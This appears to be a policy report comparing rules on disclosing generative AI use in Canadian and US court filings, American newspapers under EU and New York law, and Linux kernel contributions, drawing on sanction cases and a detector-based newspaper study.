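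By then the court had penalised a lawyer in *Hussein*, an immigration case. Court staff could not find several authorities cited in his written argument, so the court directed him to supply copies. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that he at first described the missing cases as "mis-cited". The court issued four directions before he admitted that he had used Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers, and had not checked its output. The tool had invented two cases. It had also produced a false legal test for admitting new evidence and cited a real but unrelated case to support it.

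Associate Judge Catharine Moore called the delay an attempt to mislead the court. In a second decision in June 2025, the Federal Court (2025) ordered the lawyer to pay $100 personally. Moore wrote that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use", rather than the use of AI itself. She kept the sum small partly because the lawyer had apologised and not charged his client. She also criticised the government's lawyers, who had not told the court about the invented cases or responded to any of its directions.

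The government's silence matters because, as Diner had explained, the court hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking. Here, the court had to find the problem itself. A declaration would have shown the government's lawyers which paragraphs to check, and Moore wrote that even without one, they should have reported the false cases if they had noticed them.

Moore described the rule as requiring disclosure of "any use of generative AI". That is broader than the notice and would cover even the suggestions the notice exempts, so a cautious lawyer who read her decision might declare more than one who read only the notice.

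A second case that summer supports Crampton's third explanation, deliberate disregard. Munchang Choi, who represented himself in a dispute with Lloyd's Register Canada, cited a case that did not exist. He admitted using AI for drafting and preliminary research but insisted that the citation was his own mistake. The Federal Court (2025) didn't believe him. It noted that a tribunal had told him about the declaration rule in an earlier decision and that he still had not filed a declaration. It removed his motion from the file and ordered him to pay $500 in costs.

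Amit Arora, the litigant in *Arora v. Canadian National Railway*, also represented himself. A former employee of the railway, he was challenging a human rights commission's decision to send only one of his complaints to a tribunal, and he wanted to add evidence. In a January 2026 order, according to Canadian Lawyer, Associate Judge Kathleen Ring found that he had misstated the law and cited invented cases. She attributed both to undeclared AI use and warned him about future filings, but did not penalise him for the undeclared use. He had to pay $1,000 in costs because he lost the motion.

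Arora appealed, arguing among other things that Ring's concerns about AI had led her to doubt his credibility without giving him a chance to respond. The Federal Court (2026) rejected this argument in April 2026. Justice Patrick Gleeson found that Arora's failure to declare or verify the AI text had not led Ring to any negative conclusion about his credibility or influenced her decision. Arora received a warning for not declaring the text.

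A month before the *Arora* appeal, the court imposed a heavier penalty. It ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay costs on the higher "solicitor-client" scale for relying on case law that AI had invented (Singh, 2026, *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*).

In all four cases, the problem began with citations to decisions that did not exist. A lawyer who has AI draft a brief, corrects the citations and files it without a declaration breaks the same rule but leaves the court no comparable evidence. The four cases therefore show that undeclared use exists, but not how common it is, and careless users are bound to be overrepresented among those caught.

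A false citation isn't proof of AI use either. Courtready, a company that provides legal research tools, checked nearly 2,500 of the Federal Court's own decisions from January 2025 to August 2026 and found 38 in which the name of a cited case did not match its reference code (Mach, 2026, *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*). The court has said that it will not use AI to make judgments without first consulting the public, and Courtready's co-founder, Tom Macintosh Zheng, presented the errors as innocent mistakes that readers might wrongly blame on AI. Diner, by then chief justice, said the court would review the decisions and correct them. A wrong code on a real case is a much weaker sign of AI use than a case that nobody can find, but a judge who has only the document must still infer how the error arose.

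### Ontario's certificate

Ontario's civil courts have a rule against invented citations that applies whether or not anyone used AI. Rule 4.06.1(2.1) requires every factum (a written legal argument) to include a statement signed by the party's lawyer or someone the lawyer has authorised. The signer certifies that they are satisfied "as to the authenticity of every authority cited in the factum". Moore quoted the rule in *Hussein* and described it as quite different from the approach of her own court, the Federal Court. In 2023, the Federal Court had consulted intellectual property lawyers about having senior counsel sign off on filings and met resistance.

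The certificate is much easier to enforce than the Federal Court's declaration. Every factum needs a certificate, so a clerk can see at once if it is missing, and anyone can check whether it is accurate by looking up the cases. A missing declaration is as ambiguous as a missing statement in a journal that exempts language editing. With the certificate, lawyers also don't have to decide whether AI acted as a co-author.

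However, it covers much less. In *Hussein*, a certificate would have been false about the two invented cases, but it would have been true of the irrelevant case, which was authentic, and would not have covered the made-up legal test, which was not an authority. A statement about authorities also doesn't cover invented evidence or mistranslated documents, which Crampton worried AI could produce.

A court that relies on certificates also can't learn how many litigants use AI or which passages to check more closely. Complete declarations would provide both. They might not help an investigator trace similar errors to one product, though, because the Federal Court's sample declaration lists the AI-generated paragraphs but doesn't name the tool.

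There is no good evidence on which rule prevents more false citations. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, counted 186 Canadian decisions flagging fictitious citations by early July 2026, up from 111 in March, but did not sort them by type of rule. A fair comparison would also need to account for the number of cases and the share of litigants without lawyers.

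Of the 249 bodies in that survey, 19 required parties to disclose AI use and 167 had no AI policy. Several of the 19, including the Trademarks Opposition Board, had adopted versions of the Federal Court's declaration, so the rule has spread even though few people comply with the original. Macintosh Zheng recommends that more courts require disclosure and promise not to hold it against anyone, since otherwise some litigants may stay silent. The Federal Court has made that promise since May 2024, with little visible effect. The promise binds only the judges, but Crampton also wanted opponents to read declared passages more carefully, so declaring AI use still invites closer scrutiny from the other side.

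Some bodies now combine the two approaches. The Supreme Court of Yukon, which has required disclosure since 2023, added a certification duty in 2026. At the Ontario Land Tribunal, a single declaration discloses the use of AI and confirms that the filer has reviewed and verified every authority. The tribunal can check the authorities against a legal database, but it relies on the filer's honesty about AI use. It would still do so if the declaration included a compulsory yes-or-no question about AI, although a litigant who wanted to hide AI use would then have to make a false statement instead of leaving out a sentence.

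## United States courts: disclosure orders issued, withdrawn and widened

The Federal Court of Canada applies one declaration rule to everyone who files there, but in the United States the rule often depends on the judge. A federal judge can issue a standing order, which is an instruction to everyone who files in that judge's cases. A lawyer may have to disclose AI use to one judge but not to another in the same building. The judges of a court can also adopt a local rule together, usually after inviting public comment.

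### The invented cases in *Mata* and the first orders

In May 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, to explain why they should not be sanctioned for citing six decisions that appeared to be bogus. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the court eventually sanctioned the lawyers. The *New York Times* reported the case on 27 May, and three days later Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI, according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (Grossman, Grimm and Brown, 2023).

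Starr required everyone appearing before him to file a certificate at the start of the case. On the form, the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, the signer certifies that generative AI will draft no part of any filing or that a person will check whatever it drafts, without indicating which. A lawyer who avoids AI and a lawyer who drafts every brief with it therefore sign the same certificate, which commits them to checking any AI-drafted text but doesn't show whether they use AI.

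The next judges asked lawyers to disclose their use of AI. On 6 June, Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania told filers to disclose AI used "in any way" and to certify that every citation was accurate. Two days later, Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois limited his order to generative AI, but asked which tool the filer had used and how. On the same day, Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade told filers to name the program, identify the passages it had drafted, and certify that no confidential business information had reached an unauthorised party through it.

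If a lawyer found cases with an AI search tool and then wrote the brief without AI, Baylson's order would require disclosure, Fuentes's would require it only if the tool was generative, and Vaden's would not require it.

Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* counted 23 orders by February 2024, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial judges. Judges issued more than a third of them between May and July 2023. Most orders allowed AI if the filer disclosed its use and certified that the result was accurate, but a few banned it. Michelle Yeary, a lawyer who surveyed such orders in 2026, reports that the Western District of North Carolina requires every filing to come with a certificate that nobody used AI for the research, apart from the AI built into traditional legal databases.

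### Judges who decided against disclosure

Fuentes withdrew his order almost a year after issuing it. He had found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Ill. Magistrate Judge Fuentes Talks Pulling Back AI Order*.

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the result. It dropped the proposal in June 2024. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) attributes the decision to the many lawyers who commented that they were already responsible for accuracy. But Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* reports that lawyers were split and that some wanted a stricter rule. Daniel Linna, a law lecturer at Northwestern University,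 expected the decision to dissuade other judges from issuing orders and thought those who had should revoke them.

New York's state courts made a similar choice in Part 161, a rule that took effect on 1 June 2026. The rule permits AI and provides that filers "should not be required" to disclose it, because their duties are the same either way, according to the text quoted in Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reports that a court advisory committee had argued that the best protection against invented material was a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper". Practice may still vary between courtrooms, because Part 161 includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt, as the e-discovery association ACEDS notes.

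Other courts have tightened the duty to check AI output without adding a duty to disclose its use. The Eastern District of Texas had separate local AI rules for lawyers and for people without lawyers. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) describes the court's plan to extend the second rule, which requires verification of AI output, to all litigants from December 2025. It says the court made the plan after seeing more filings with unchecked AI content. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges adopted a verification requirement in 2026 and threatened to end the cases of people who ignore it.

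### Wider rules in Texas, Colorado, Florida and Georgia

The Northern District of Texas, a trial court within the Fifth Circuit, adopted a court-wide disclosure rule in the same month that the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposal. Under *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024), anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page under a separate heading. The judge may then ask which parts AI helped prepare. Anyone who files a brief without the heading certifies that no part of it involved generative AI. The rule took effect in September 2024.

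Several judges now require a statement about AI use in every filing, even if no one used AI. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) has required this in Judge Wang's Colorado courtroom since December 2025. Everyone who helped draft a filing must sign. If AI drafted any of the text, they must also certify that a person reviewed it and that the cited authorities exist.

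Two Florida judges followed in 2026. In April, Judge Wendy Berger issued the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order* (2026), which requires each filing to end with a certification that either nobody used generative AI or a person reviewed what it drafted. She may strike a filing that doesn't comply, and a party that repeatedly fails to comply can lose the case.

Judge Anne-Leigh Moe went further in May. The Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires filers to copy one of two certifications word for word and sign it under penalty of perjury. Each is more than 200 words long. Filers who used AI must describe how they used it and certify that they personally read every case. Filers who aren't sure whether a tool counts as AI must disclose it, but ordinary use of Westlaw, LexisNexis or a search engine is exempt.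 Moe also gave the parties ten days to withdraw earlier filings or certify that they had met the existing rules.

By October 2026, judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, required filers to disclose AI used to prepare, draft or even review a filing, and to certify their citations. The requirement came after a prosecutor in another Georgia county used AI to draft papers in the murder case of Hannah Payne and the Georgia Supreme Court found citations to nonexistent cases in the record, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026).

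In June 2026 a tracker run by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, listed 145 entries under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification", 357 that suggested caution and five that prohibited AI. Some of the 145 require only that the work be checked, so fewer than 145 are disclosure orders. The tracker also covers state courts and individual decisions, such as an October 2025 case in which Wang warned a litigant about repeated misuse of AI. Law360 had counted 28 orders by June 2024, but it included only those by federal trial judges, so comparing its figure with the 145 would exaggerate the growth.

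### What each design leaves in the court file

| Design | Examples | What the file shows if a filer used AI and complied | What a missing statement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only if AI was used | Baylson, Fuentes, Northern District of Texas | That the filer used AI, and under some orders which tool | No AI use, or a breach |
| Certify every filing either way | Wang, Berger, Moe | That the filer used AI, and under Moe's order how | A breach |
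| Rely on the duty to check | New York, Connecticut | Nothing about AI | Nothing |

A rule that requires disclosure only after AI use places no burden on people who don't use AI, but, as in Canada, a missing disclosure could mean either that the filer didn't use AI or that they concealed it. Under the Texas rule, a lawyer who conceals AI use has made a false certification, though a reader still can't tell which of the briefs without the heading are honest.

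If every filing needs a certification, leaving it out is always a breach, but everyone has to do extra paperwork, including people who have never used AI. The wording also affects which uses are disclosed. Wang's order covers AI used in "preparing" a filing, but her sample denial states only that AI did not "draft" it. A lawyer who used a chatbot only for research could truthfully sign the sample and leave the research unrecorded. Moe's certification covers use "in any way", which includes research but also trivial uses, so its value to a reader depends on the description the filer adds.

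Where courts rely on the duty to check, AI use is recorded only if someone asks about it. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* explains that a New York judge may still question a lawyer about AI, especially after spotting a suspicious citation. By then, the answer depends on the lawyer's honesty and memory, and on any records the lawyer or the AI provider kept.

Two federal judges in California have tried to preserve that evidence. Peter Kang and Araceli Martínez-Olguín advise lawyers to keep all the prompts they used to generate content for filings, in case they become relevant, Law360 reports. According to Yeary, Kang's order requires parties to identify AI-drafted text when they file it and keep a record of those passages. They must also keep their prompts to show that they followed the order, including its confidentiality requirements. The prompts stay with the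 lawyer unless the court asks for them. An investigator could use them to tell whether a lawyer asked for a grammar check or a whole argument, which is usually impossible from a one-line certification.

### Is the duty to check enough?

Grossman, Grimm and Brown argue that special orders on AI are unnecessary. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already requires anyone who signs a court paper to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis and that its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them. Someone who cites cases supplied by ChatGPT without looking them up breaks that rule. Professional codes add duties of competence, honesty towards the court and confidentiality, and a lawyer who violates them can be disbarred. Grossman, Grimm and Brown doubt that one judge's standing order will deter a careless lawyer who isn't deterred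 by these penalties.

They also think the orders do harm. Lawyers may not know whether they have to report using Grammarly or the AI features of a legal database. A disclosure could expose work product, the preparatory material that US law largely protects from the other side. Grossman told Law360 that lawyers who have to save every prompt are likely to avoid AI altogether. That would deprive clients of savings. Outright bans would take a cheap source of help from people who can't afford a lawyer.

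Some of these objections concern individual orders more than disclosure itself. Grossman, Grimm and Brown would accept a court-wide rule adopted after public comment, which is how the Northern District of Texas adopted its rule. They also see no problem with asking people without lawyers to disclose AI help, since some authorities already require them to disclose that a lawyer secretly helped them. But Rule 11 also binds people without lawyers, so if it makes disclosure redundant for lawyers, it should make it redundant for them too, unless disclosure has some value beyond enforcing accuracy.

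Judges who defend the orders mostly see them as reminders. Kang told Law360 that lawyers caught with invented cases keep saying they didn't know AI could produce them, and a published order makes that excuse harder to use. Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania wanted lawyers to put "their own skin in the game". Moe's reason was that a person can produce a filing with AI quickly, but the court must spend public money finding out that the cases it cites don't exist.

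However, a court can remind filers to check their work without requiring disclosure. The Southern District of Texas' *General Order 2025-04* (2025) warns them to check AI drafts and cites Rule 11. The better argument for disclosure is that a Rule 11 signature is the same on every paper, so it gives an opponent no reason to examine one brief more closely than another. Yeary tells lawyers to read their opponents' AI certifications carefully and use them to challenge filings, which also gives those opponents a reason not to disclose.

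Neither side has good evidence that its approach prevents invented citations. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reported in 2025 that lawyers kept filing them after dozens of federal judges had adopted AI orders and rules. But Rule 11 was in force throughout, so the continuing problem is evidence against both approaches. A useful test would compare similar cases before judges with and without disclosure orders.

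### Does a compulsory certification violate free speech?

In *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition*, the plaintiff argued that Wang's standing order unconstitutionally compelled speech, violated due process and equal protection, intruded on work product and amounted to legislating from the bench. Wang rejected the challenge in April 2026. In the passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026), Wang concludes that the arguments "are without merit" but gives no detailed reasoning.

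The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, treats a statement about AI as a procedural fact similar to others that courts already require. Lawyers must state how many words a brief contains, confirm that they have sent it to the other side, and disclose who paid for certain outside submissions. The blog suggests that an order to include the Pledge of Allegiance, by contrast, might be unconstitutional because it would compel lawyers to express a viewpoint.

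The comparison with existing rules is persuasive, but the decision carries limited weight as a precedent. Wang was ruling on her own order, and a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges. She also rejected the work-product argument in a case about a short certification. Another court could treat a demand for prompts differently, because prompts would reveal much more of a lawyer's thinking.

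### What is known about compliance

No US court appears to have published a count comparable to the Canadian one. Some litigants do comply. For example, Citizens Project (2024) and three other civic groups included a section headed "Certification Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence" in a brief they filed in a Colorado federal court. But individual examples can't show how common compliance is.

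As in Canada, the known breaches were mostly discovered through errors. In *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc* (2025), an employment case in the Northern District of Texas, a lawyer had ChatGPT compare two job descriptions and put its results into his client's sworn declaration. Eleven statements that the declaration attributed to her old job description were not in it. His brief relied on the declaration but had no heading disclosing the use of AI. He filed a notice explaining what he had done only after the employer's lawyers found the false quotations.

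Judge Ed Kinkeade held that the missing heading amounted to a false certification. He ordered the lawyer to pay for the employer's reply and take two hours of courses on AI. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) presents the sanctions as a penalty for non-disclosure, but Kinkeade based them on the false facts and the resulting breach of Rule 11. He could have imposed the same penalty without the disclosure rule, which gives some support to Grossman, Grimm and Brown.

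In another case, a lawyer for the businessman Mike Lindell did not admit using AI for a brief until a Colorado judge asked, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. The brief misquoted some cases and cited others that did not exist.

The spread of disclosure orders doesn't show that more lawyers disclose their use of AI. Where every filing needs a certification, the number of statements about AI will rise sharply even if nearly all lawyers certify that they didn't use it. Some judges also adopted their rules because they had seen more misuse, so a new order may be a response to poor practice.

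Courts that require a certification in every filing could measure part of the problem from their own records. A clerk could count how many filings lack a certification and how many report AI use, but the records would not show how many falsely deny it.

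## Newspapers: AI-written text that readers are not told about

Newspaper readers can't order anyone to disclose their use of AI, as a judge can with lawyers, so they find out only if the newspaper or someone who writes for it decides to tell them. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, tried to measure how much AI text newspapers publish and how often they disclose it. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and checked each with the AI detector Pangram.

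The team came from the University of Maryland, other universities and Pangram Labs, which makes the detector. Several co-authors are from the company, including its co-founder Bradley Emi, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. The company benefits if people believe that AI text is widespread and that its product can find it, so the checks on the detector deserve particular attention.

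### Where the AI text appeared

Pangram flagged 17,059 articles, or 9.1%. It labeled 57% of these as AI-generated and 43% as mixed, meaning that only some passages resembled AI text. A mixed label doesn't show whether AI drafted the article or edited it.

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. This gap is misleading about the typical small newspaper, because a minority of small newspapers publish a great deal of AI text while many publish little or none. When Russell and colleagues calculated a share for each newspaper, the averages were 5.0% for large newspapers and 8.5% for small ones, and the medians were 1.8% and 2.9%. The comparison of newspapers includes only 24 large ones, and circulation figures, mostly from 2019, were available for only about half of the newspapers in the study.

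Some of the variation is between owners. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles from the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but less than 1% from Hearst. Advance Publications relied heavily on AI for weather reports, 81% of which Pangram flagged. Boone used AI across more topics, including in two-thirds of its science and technology articles.

Articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, had a higher rate than English ones (31% against 8%). Machine translation of human writing probably doesn't explain the gap, because Pangram's AI scores usually went down when the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages.

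In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* as containing AI text, compared with 0.7% of their other articles, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio was about 10 at the *Post* and 1.6 at the *Times*. In a longer series of 44,803 opinion pieces from the three newspapers, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most writers of flagged pieces were occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5%.

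### How the researchers checked the detector

Pangram's makers put its false-positive rate on news at about 0.001%. Russell and colleagues cite an outside test that put it at 0.08%, and they also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 articles, roughly 1% of its flags. But in the news pages of the three national newspapers, false positives might account for one flag in seven.

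Of 500 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated, the rival detector GPTZero classed 108 as human-written. Russell and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how the two detectors treat mixed text, but Pangram may also have been wrong about some of the articles. Even if GPTZero were right about all 108, and Pangram had the same error rate on the other articles it classed as AI-generated, thousands of AI-generated articles would remain.

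The researchers also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. One newspaper, in an article about its own history, claimed to print five days a week when it prints only two. Another article quoted speakers at a public meeting, but most of the quotations were not in the transcript. The comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because AI text was more common in small newspapers and in some subjects, where errors may be more frequent anyway.

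### Seven disclosures in 200 flagged articles

Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Allowing for sampling error, the true share for articles chosen this way is probably between 2% and 7%. Earlier versions of the paper reported a smaller check, which found five disclosures in 100 articles, and their July 2026 conference abstract still gives that figure.

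The latest version also reports that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use, but this figure seems to describe their policies, not their articles. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had one that allowed it, and two had one that prohibited it. The 186 without a policy and the two that prohibited AI make up exactly 94%.

Almost none of the articles carried a disclosure, but few of the newspapers had a public rule requiring one. Some may have had internal rules, which an outsider can't check. Compliance can only be measured at newspapers with a disclosure rule, and seven disclosures are too few to estimate a compliance rate.

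The newspapers with bans are the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper that calls AI-written content "unacceptable in all circumstances". Both were in the sample because Pangram had flagged an article on their sites. Readers of those articles can't tell whether the detector was wrong, the text came from outside the newsroom, or someone broke the rule.

The sample also gave a small weekly the same weight as a chain's busiest site, which matters because some publishers label one kind of article consistently. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, reports, for example, that Advance's PennLive ended a weather story with a note that AI had produced "an initial draft" and that its staff had reviewed and edited it. If Advance labels most of its AI weather stories, the share of all flagged articles with a disclosure could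 be higher than the sample's 3.5%.

A smaller part of the study followed ten reporters over time, using 20,132 articles they had published before and after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged almost none of the articles from before the release, but it flagged 16% of those from 2023, 36% from 2024 and 40% from 2025. Following the same people can help distinguish a disclosure norm that decayed from one that never formed. None of the ten told readers about their use of AI, so they had no habit of disclosure that could have weakened. The low rate in the older articles is also evidence that the reporters' personal styles did not trigger the detector.

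Russell and colleagues chose these reporters because Pangram had flagged at least three recent articles by each of them, so their rates of AI use are far from typical. The researchers emailed those with public addresses to ask about AI, and nobody replied.

### Who could have told the reader

A staff reporter who uses AI can tell an editor or add a note to the article. Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters log their AI use as they work, because a log allows more informative disclosure. An editor who later finds an invented quotation could also use the log to trace where the quotation came from.

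Newspapers depend on guest opinion writers to disclose their use of AI. Russell and colleagues recommend that editors ask contributors for a statement about AI use when they submit their work. The science news site The Transmitter has a similar *AI Editorial Policy*, under which contributors tell their editors about any use of generative AI, and the site labels substantial use for readers, naming the tool where relevant. If a contributor told the editor that AI had polished a few sentences, readers might see no label, but the editor would have a record to consult if a question came up later.

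Newspapers also print a lot of text from outside suppliers. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 articles that closely matched another article in their collection, and the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, was the most frequent source. Pangram flagged 3% of the exact copies and 14% of the looser ones. It also flagged answers in *Dear Annie*, an advice column that appears on many newspapers' sites. A local editor can pass on a supplier's disclosure but may not know when one is missing, so a supplier's omission carries over to every newspaper that prints the text.

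AI text can also enter newspapers through the people reporters quote. Among articles with quotations long enough to test, the researchers found 1,376 that contained at least one AI-flagged quotation. Pangram classed 973 of these articles as human-written. A school official or company may have sent the reporter a statement drafted by a chatbot, in which case the reporter could honestly deny using AI and still publish AI text. The exact counts are doubtful because the detector is less reliable on short passages.

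When a publisher automates its articles, no reporter can disclose the use of AI, so the duty falls on the publisher alone. Russell and colleagues describe one site, the Argonaut, as an entirely AI-generated newspaper with invented reporters in its bylines. Those false bylines are a much more serious problem than the missing AI label.

### Newsroom rules since 2023

Newsrooms began using generative AI soon after ChatGPT's release. In a 2023 AP survey, about 70% of journalists said their organisations used it for tasks such as transcribing interviews, drafting headlines and translating, according to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*. AP and the *Guardian* published standards that year. Russell and colleagues cite these standards as examples of rules that emphasise accountability to readers.

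In September 2025, Business Insider moved towards wider use of AI when its editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, sent staff a memo setting out rules for it. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* summarises the change as permission to draft stories with AI, "possibly without telling readers". Months earlier, the head of Business Insider's parent company, Axel Springer, had urged employees to use AI in their daily work. Roush (2025), in *Business Insider and its ChatGPT writing guidelines*, quotes the account of the memo in Status, the media newsletter that broke the story.

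Status reported that the rules "stop short of offering transparency to readers", meaning they did not promise disclosure. That is different from telling journalists to conceal their use of AI, and a reporter could presumably still have added a note.

A month later, the newsroom's union objected to a new "Business Insider AI" author page. According to the union's statement, which Roush (2025) reproduced, the page announced that AI would draft news stories and human editors would edit them. No such stories had appeared yet. The union had demanded that AI never write stories, but readers would at least have known from the byline that AI had drafted these. If a staff reporter used AI for a first draft under the September memo, readers might see only the reporter's name.

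Business Insider's case doesn't show that newsrooms in general became less open. In the Maryland sample, 93% of newspapers had no public AI policy, so there is little evidence to establish a trend in either direction. Publishers have a commercial reason to avoid labels, because readers often trust labelled stories less in experiments covered in a later section.

### The European exception for reviewed text

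Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

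Most newspapers have editors who review articles and a publisher who is responsible for them, so the exemption could cover nearly everything they print. An editor could approve an AI-written article without changing a word, and the newspaper would not have to label it. The duty to label mainly affects sites that publish AI text without reviewing it or without anyone taking responsibility for it.

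The exemption lets responsibility substitute for disclosure, much as New York's state courts rely on a lawyer's signature. This has some merit, because readers who find an error know whom to hold responsible, and the publisher has a reason to prevent errors. But readers can't tell from the published article how thorough the review was. If editors reviewed the American articles in the Maryland fact-check, they missed errors in 41 of the 100 AI-generated ones.

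### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice at the top of news content that generative AI "substantially" created, or a spoken notice at the start of a recording. Content eligible for copyright registration would be exempt. The bill covers newsletters and podcasts as well as newspapers. The state's attorney general could seek a court order against violations, and courts could impose penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

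US copyright law protects work with enough human authorship, so an article that contains AI text can still qualify, depending on what people contributed. An editor's approval alone would probably not be enough. The European and New York rules can therefore give different answers for the same article:

| How the newspaper made the article | EU AI Act, if someone holds editorial responsibility | New York bill |
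|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it | Disclosure | Notice |
| AI wrote it and an editor approved it unchanged | No disclosure | Probably a notice |
| AI drafted it and an editor rewrote much of it | No disclosure | Probably no notice |

Critics disagree about the effect of the copyright exemption. The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* predicts that the bill may change little, because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, expects a heavy burden, because newsrooms would have to settle an uncertain legal question for every article. The institute thinks cautious editors would label everything or stop using AI, and that small newsrooms would suffer most.

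The broadcasters' prediction seems more accurate for ordinary journalism, where people do most of the writing. R Street's concern is more plausible for lightly edited AI drafts, such as local weather stories, where editors would have to guess how much rewriting makes them authors. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to resist a notice, because accepting that the law requires one would mean accepting that the article can't be registered for copyright.

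The broadcasters also warn that a station could be liable for a supplier's AI text without knowing about it. The bill makes no exception for publishers who didn't know, and it doesn't require anyone to keep records of AI use. The attorney general could issue subpoenas, but an investigation might have only the finished article and the memories of the people who worked on it to go on. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows that earlier drafts had separate sections on disclosure to news workers and oversight of AI systems, but legislators removed them.

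The bill may also face a constitutional challenge. R Street argues that it conflicts with Supreme Court decisions that keep the government out of editorial choices. That objection is stronger here than against the court orders on AI, because the state has much less authority over what newspapers print than judges have over court filings. Supporters, including the bill's Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, argue that readers' falling trust in the news justifies a notice, according to The Post-Journal's *Fair News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026).

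The Senate passed the bill on 4 June 2026 with 53 votes in favour, and the Assembly passed it the next day, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. As of 4 November, Governor Kathy Hochul had still not made a decision on it (NYPIRG, *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate*, 2026).

Later that month, Hochul vetoed a separate bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected that it applied to all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work, and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The news bill is open to a similar objection because it covers entertainment programming, but its copyright exemption makes it much narrower. The news bill would take effect 60 days after becoming law.

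## The Linux kernel: a disclosure tag adopted and then cut back

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and, as part of Android, most smartphones. Its developers discuss changes in public emails and keep a permanent history of those they accept, so anyone can read both the code and the arguments that led to it. In February 2026 they adopted a rule that contributors should name the AI tool they had used and the version of its model. By August they had removed both details from the rule, although the number of disclosures was rising fast.

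### What a sign-off certifies

A developer emails a proposed change, called a patch, to the people who work on that part of the kernel. They comment on it, and the developer often sends several revised versions. If the maintainer in charge of that part accepts the patch, it becomes a commit. Linus Torvalds, who started the project, then collects the maintainers' commits, mostly during a "merge window" of about two weeks. He closes the window by publishing a first test version, such as 7.2-rc1, and publishes more until the release is ready.

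Most commits end with several trailers, which kernel developers call tags. Every contributor must add a "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies one of three things: that they created at least part of the patch and have the right to submit it, that they based it on work with a suitable open-source licence, or that they are passing on a patch someone else has certified. The tag certifies the right to submit the code but doesn't show who or what wrote it. Developers disagree about whether AI-written code fits any of the three descriptions.

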